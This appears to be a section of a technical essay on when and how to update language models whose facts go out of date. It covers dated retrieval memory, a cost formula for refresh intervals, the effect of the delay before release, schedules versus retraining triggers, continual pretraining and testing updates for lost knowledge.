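A simpler method is enough for facts that have only one value at a time. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, which stores a fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8000". When a new value arrives for the same subject and relation, MemStrata closes the old entry and records when it stopped being valid. Ordinary retrieval looks for text similar to the question, so it finds both port numbers without identifying the current one. Similarity is also a poor way to detect contradictions. On 98 labelled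 pairs, its AUROC for picking out duplicates was 0.59, because changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does.

On four small sets of software facts that had changed, ordinary retrieval gave the outdated value 15–40% of the time when the model had to answer. With MemStrata, the rate was 0–3%. Its retrieval took about two seconds, compared with 16 to 18 seconds for methods that used a language model to check the results.

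These tests suit the method unusually well because every fact follows a template and has exactly one value, and the newer value always arrives second. An agent that read an old manual today would replace the correct port number with the old one, unless it also recorded the manual's date. Yadav also works for the company that makes MemStrata. Still, the principle is sound, and dated answer keys rely on it too.

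### How often to refresh the model

Lookups deal with one question at a time. The developer also has to decide when to refresh the whole model. Suppose a refresh costs $K$ and happens every $T$ years. Facts change at the rate $\lambda = \ln 2 / h$ a year, users ask $r$ questions a year, and each outdated answer loses $L$. After $t$ years, a share of about $\lambda t$ of the answers is outdated, so the loss over one cycle is

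$$\int_0^T \lambda r L\,t\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda r L T^2$$

Adding $K$ and dividing by $T$ gives the cost per year:

$$\frac{K}{T} + \frac{\lambda r L T}{2}$$

The first term falls as $T$ grows and the second rises. Setting the slope to zero gives the cheapest interval:

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\lambda r L}}$$

Shops use a formula of the same form to decide how often to reorder stock.

In an invented example, a refresh costs $2 million, facts have a four-year half-life, users ask 10 million questions a year and each outdated answer costs $1. The decay rate $\lambda$ is then 0.173 per year, and the refresh interval $T$ that minimizes total cost is 1.52 years, or about 18 months. At that interval, refreshes and outdated answers each cost about $1.32 million a year, for a total of about $2.63 million.

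The loss per outdated answer is very hard to estimate, but errors in the estimate have a limited effect. If the true loss is four times the estimate, the best interval between refreshes is half as long as calculated. Refreshing at twice or half the best rate raises the yearly cost by 25%.

The formula assumes that facts change at a constant rate, that questions arrive steadily and that a refresh brings every answer up to date without losing anything. It also assumes that the share of outdated answers rises at a constant rate, although the rise should slow as fewer unchanged facts remain. Using the exact curve lengthens the interval in the example to 20 months.

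$r$ should include only questions the model answers from its weights. This matters more than the shape of the curve. With the worked example's costs and mix of slow, middle and fast facts, the exact curves give an interval of about 22 months. If the model looks up the middle and fast facts instead, the interval grows to about five years, and by then the lookup rule would cover the slow facts as well. Outdated facts alone are therefore a weak reason to replace a model that searches reliably, but a much stronger reason to replace one that runs offline.

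### The wait before release

A refreshed model is already out of date when it comes out. If its knowledge ended $g$ years before release, the outdated share $t$ years after release is about $\lambda(g+t)$, and the yearly cost becomes

$$\frac{K}{T} + \frac{\lambda r L T}{2} + \lambda r L g$$

The last term doesn't contain $T$, so the wait adds to the cost without changing the best interval. In the example, a six-month wait adds $870,000 a year, a third of the previous total. Refreshing more often doesn't reduce this cost, because each new model would arrive just as late. Each month cut from the wait saves about $144,000 a year.

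The wait runs from the effective cutoff, not the stated one. (With the exact curve, a long wait does lengthen the best interval slightly, because fewer facts are left to change.)

### Schedules and triggers

A developer could retrain a model when it shows signs of being too outdated, rather than on a fixed schedule. Research on smaller machine-learning systems has compared the two approaches, mostly for models that sort data into categories.

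Many such systems use drift detectors, which trigger retraining when the data or the model's errors change by more than chance would explain. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) point out that some real changes aren't worth acting on. They imagine an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. If the price of studio flats changes, a detector may trigger retraining that would hardly benefit those customers.

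The CARA method estimates the extra errors from not retraining, using data similar to what users are asking about, and weighs them against the cost of retraining. One version retrains when the current loss passes a threshold, and another when the total loss since the last retraining does. On real data, CARA was more accurate than drift detectors and retrained less often.

The refresh formula gives a threshold for the second version, because at the best interval the loss built up since the last refresh, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda r L T^2$, equals $K$. The developer in the example could therefore refresh whenever outdated answers have cost $2 million since the last refresh. This gives the same 18-month interval if facts change steadily, and a shorter one if a round of elections changes many answers at once.

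Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast how well both the current model and a retrained one would perform. Their method beat the alternatives on seven datasets. They report that drift detectors work well when retraining is cheap but trigger it far too often when it is expensive, as it usually is for language models.

They also prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings worth doing over $n$ periods:

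$$n - \sqrt{\alpha/\delta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every answer wrong for one period, and $\delta$ is the most that one more period of data can reduce the error rate. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\delta$ is one percentage point a month, the limit is two retrainings over one year. Over ten years the limit is 110, while the refresh formula gives about eight, so the limit is informative only for short plans.

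Fixed schedules did surprisingly well in the largest comparison. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulations with a limited number of retrainings and a delay before each new model took over. These are the average accuracies after a change in synthetic data, for models that stay frozen between retrainings:

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
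| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Drift detector | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold often reacted to noise and used up most of its retrainings before anything had changed. The drift detector was not sensitive enough, especially to gradual change. Triggers performed better only when the data kept switching back and forth, and that advantage could be due to chance.

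Dasari also found that if training and release take longer than the planned interval, the next retraining comes due while the last one is still under way, and the system skips it. In one setting, a 520-step delay with a 500-step interval halved the number of retrainings.

The simulations used a simple linear classifier that was given the correct answer immediately after each prediction. They show that a schedule can beat a crude trigger, but not whether it beats one that takes costs into account, because they didn't test CARA or the forecasting method.

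A good trigger is easier to build for stored facts than it was in these experiments. The dated list shows which answers have changed, so the developer doesn't have to infer change from a noisy stream of errors. A sensible policy is to set a provisional refresh date with the formula, update the running loss from the list each month, and refresh sooner if the loss reaches $K$ before then.

### Updating without starting over

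The best interval between refreshes depends heavily on the cost of a refresh, $K$. If a refresh cost $500,000 instead of $2 million, the best interval in the example would fall from 18 months to nine. One way to cut the cost is continual pretraining, in which the developer keeps training the existing model on new text.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared updating a model with training a new one from scratch in *TiC-LM*, using 114 web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion weights on the first crawl and then updated them with each later crawl in turn. They also trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart, each on all the crawls up to its cutoff.

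The best updated model trained each month on half new crawl text and half text from older crawls (replay), and its learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) shrank over the years. On general web text, it roughly matched the seven retrained models on older months and did better on current ones, with 2.6 times less computing in total. Updating also produced a new version for every crawl instead of every two years.

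When a model was updated each month without replay, and its learning rate returned to the same peak each time, its perplexity on older months ended up about 9% higher than that of a model retrained on everything. Replay improved predictions of the documentation for NumPy, a code library with origins in the 1990s, but worsened them for PyTorch, which came out in 2016, after most of the older crawls. Retraining from scratch still gave better results on NumPy and slightly better ones on a set of general ability tests.

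Training a model on a new month's crawl also doesn't guarantee that it learns that month's facts. Performance on a given month's Wikipedia often peaked years after the model had trained on that month's crawl. Much of a new crawl is old text, as the perplexity tests on dated documents showed. The examiner should therefore measure the effective cutoff again after each update instead of assuming that it has moved forward by a month. Li and colleagues measured time effects only through perplexity, so their results don't show how many questions about changed facts the updated models would answer correctly.

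Anyone retraining a model has to choose how much of the training text should be recent. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* compared small models trained on all the web text up to a given year with others trained on only the last five years. The models trained on recent text were usually better at predicting the next year's web pages and medical papers, but had no clear advantage on scientific papers from arXiv. Thomas and colleagues then trained the models a little further on papers from a single year. The newest year was always the best choice for medicine, but it was best for arXiv in only 12 of 18 cases.

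A recent test is a good way to choose between the two kinds of model. The kind that did better on the latest year's text also did better on the next year's in 97% of cases. For web pages, choosing based on five-year-old results was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Recent examples also helped when the labelling budget was fixed. In classifying software flaws, taking all the examples from the latest year instead of spreading them over all earlier years raised the next year's accuracy by 2.6 points on average.

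Another approach leaves the large model as it is, without recent information, and adds a smaller one tuned on recent text. *Dynamic Model Switching to Mitigate Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Pinninti, Kamila and colleagues, 2026) trains a switch that sends each request to one of the two. The paper reports a balanced trade-off between precision and recall on five datasets, which is a more modest claim than higher accuracy. The small model also goes out of date, but its lower $K$ makes frequent refreshes practical. The switch still has to pick out the questions that need recent information, just as a lookup rule does.

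### Testing for lost knowledge

The refresh formula assumes that nothing gets lost, and an overall score can hide it when something does. In the messier version of the worked example, the model is right on 618 unchanged facts and 42 changed ones. Suppose a refreshed model gets 150 more of the changed facts right. Among the unchanged ones, it now misses 50 that the old model knew and gets 30 that the old model missed. Its total rises from 660 to 790, which looks like a clear success. But McNemar's test on the unchanged facts gives

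$$z = \frac{50 - 30}{\sqrt{50 + 30}} = 2.2$$

so the update has probably damaged some of what the model knew.

No developer should release an update without a test of this kind:

1. Before the update, save the old model's answers to questions about unchanged facts, and to dated questions about the past, such as who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2016.
2. Ask the updated model the same questions with the same prompts and settings, and with search off.
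3. For each kind of fact, count the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.
4. Decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, and hold the release if the loss exceeds it, even if the total score has risen.

The dated questions detect forgetting that present-tense questions would miss, since a model can learn the new chair's name and forget the old one. Perplexity can't replace these questions. In *TiC-LM*, models trained without replay predicted old web pages noticeably worse but stayed competitive on the parts of Wikipedia that had not changed.

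Small losses also add up when updates are frequent. If each monthly update permanently erased 2% of what the model knew, 30% would be gone after 18 updates, more than the 22% of facts that changed in that time in the worked example. A single 2% loss would be about 12 of the 618 facts, which is easy to mistake for noise. The examiner should therefore compare every update with the first version as well as the previous one.
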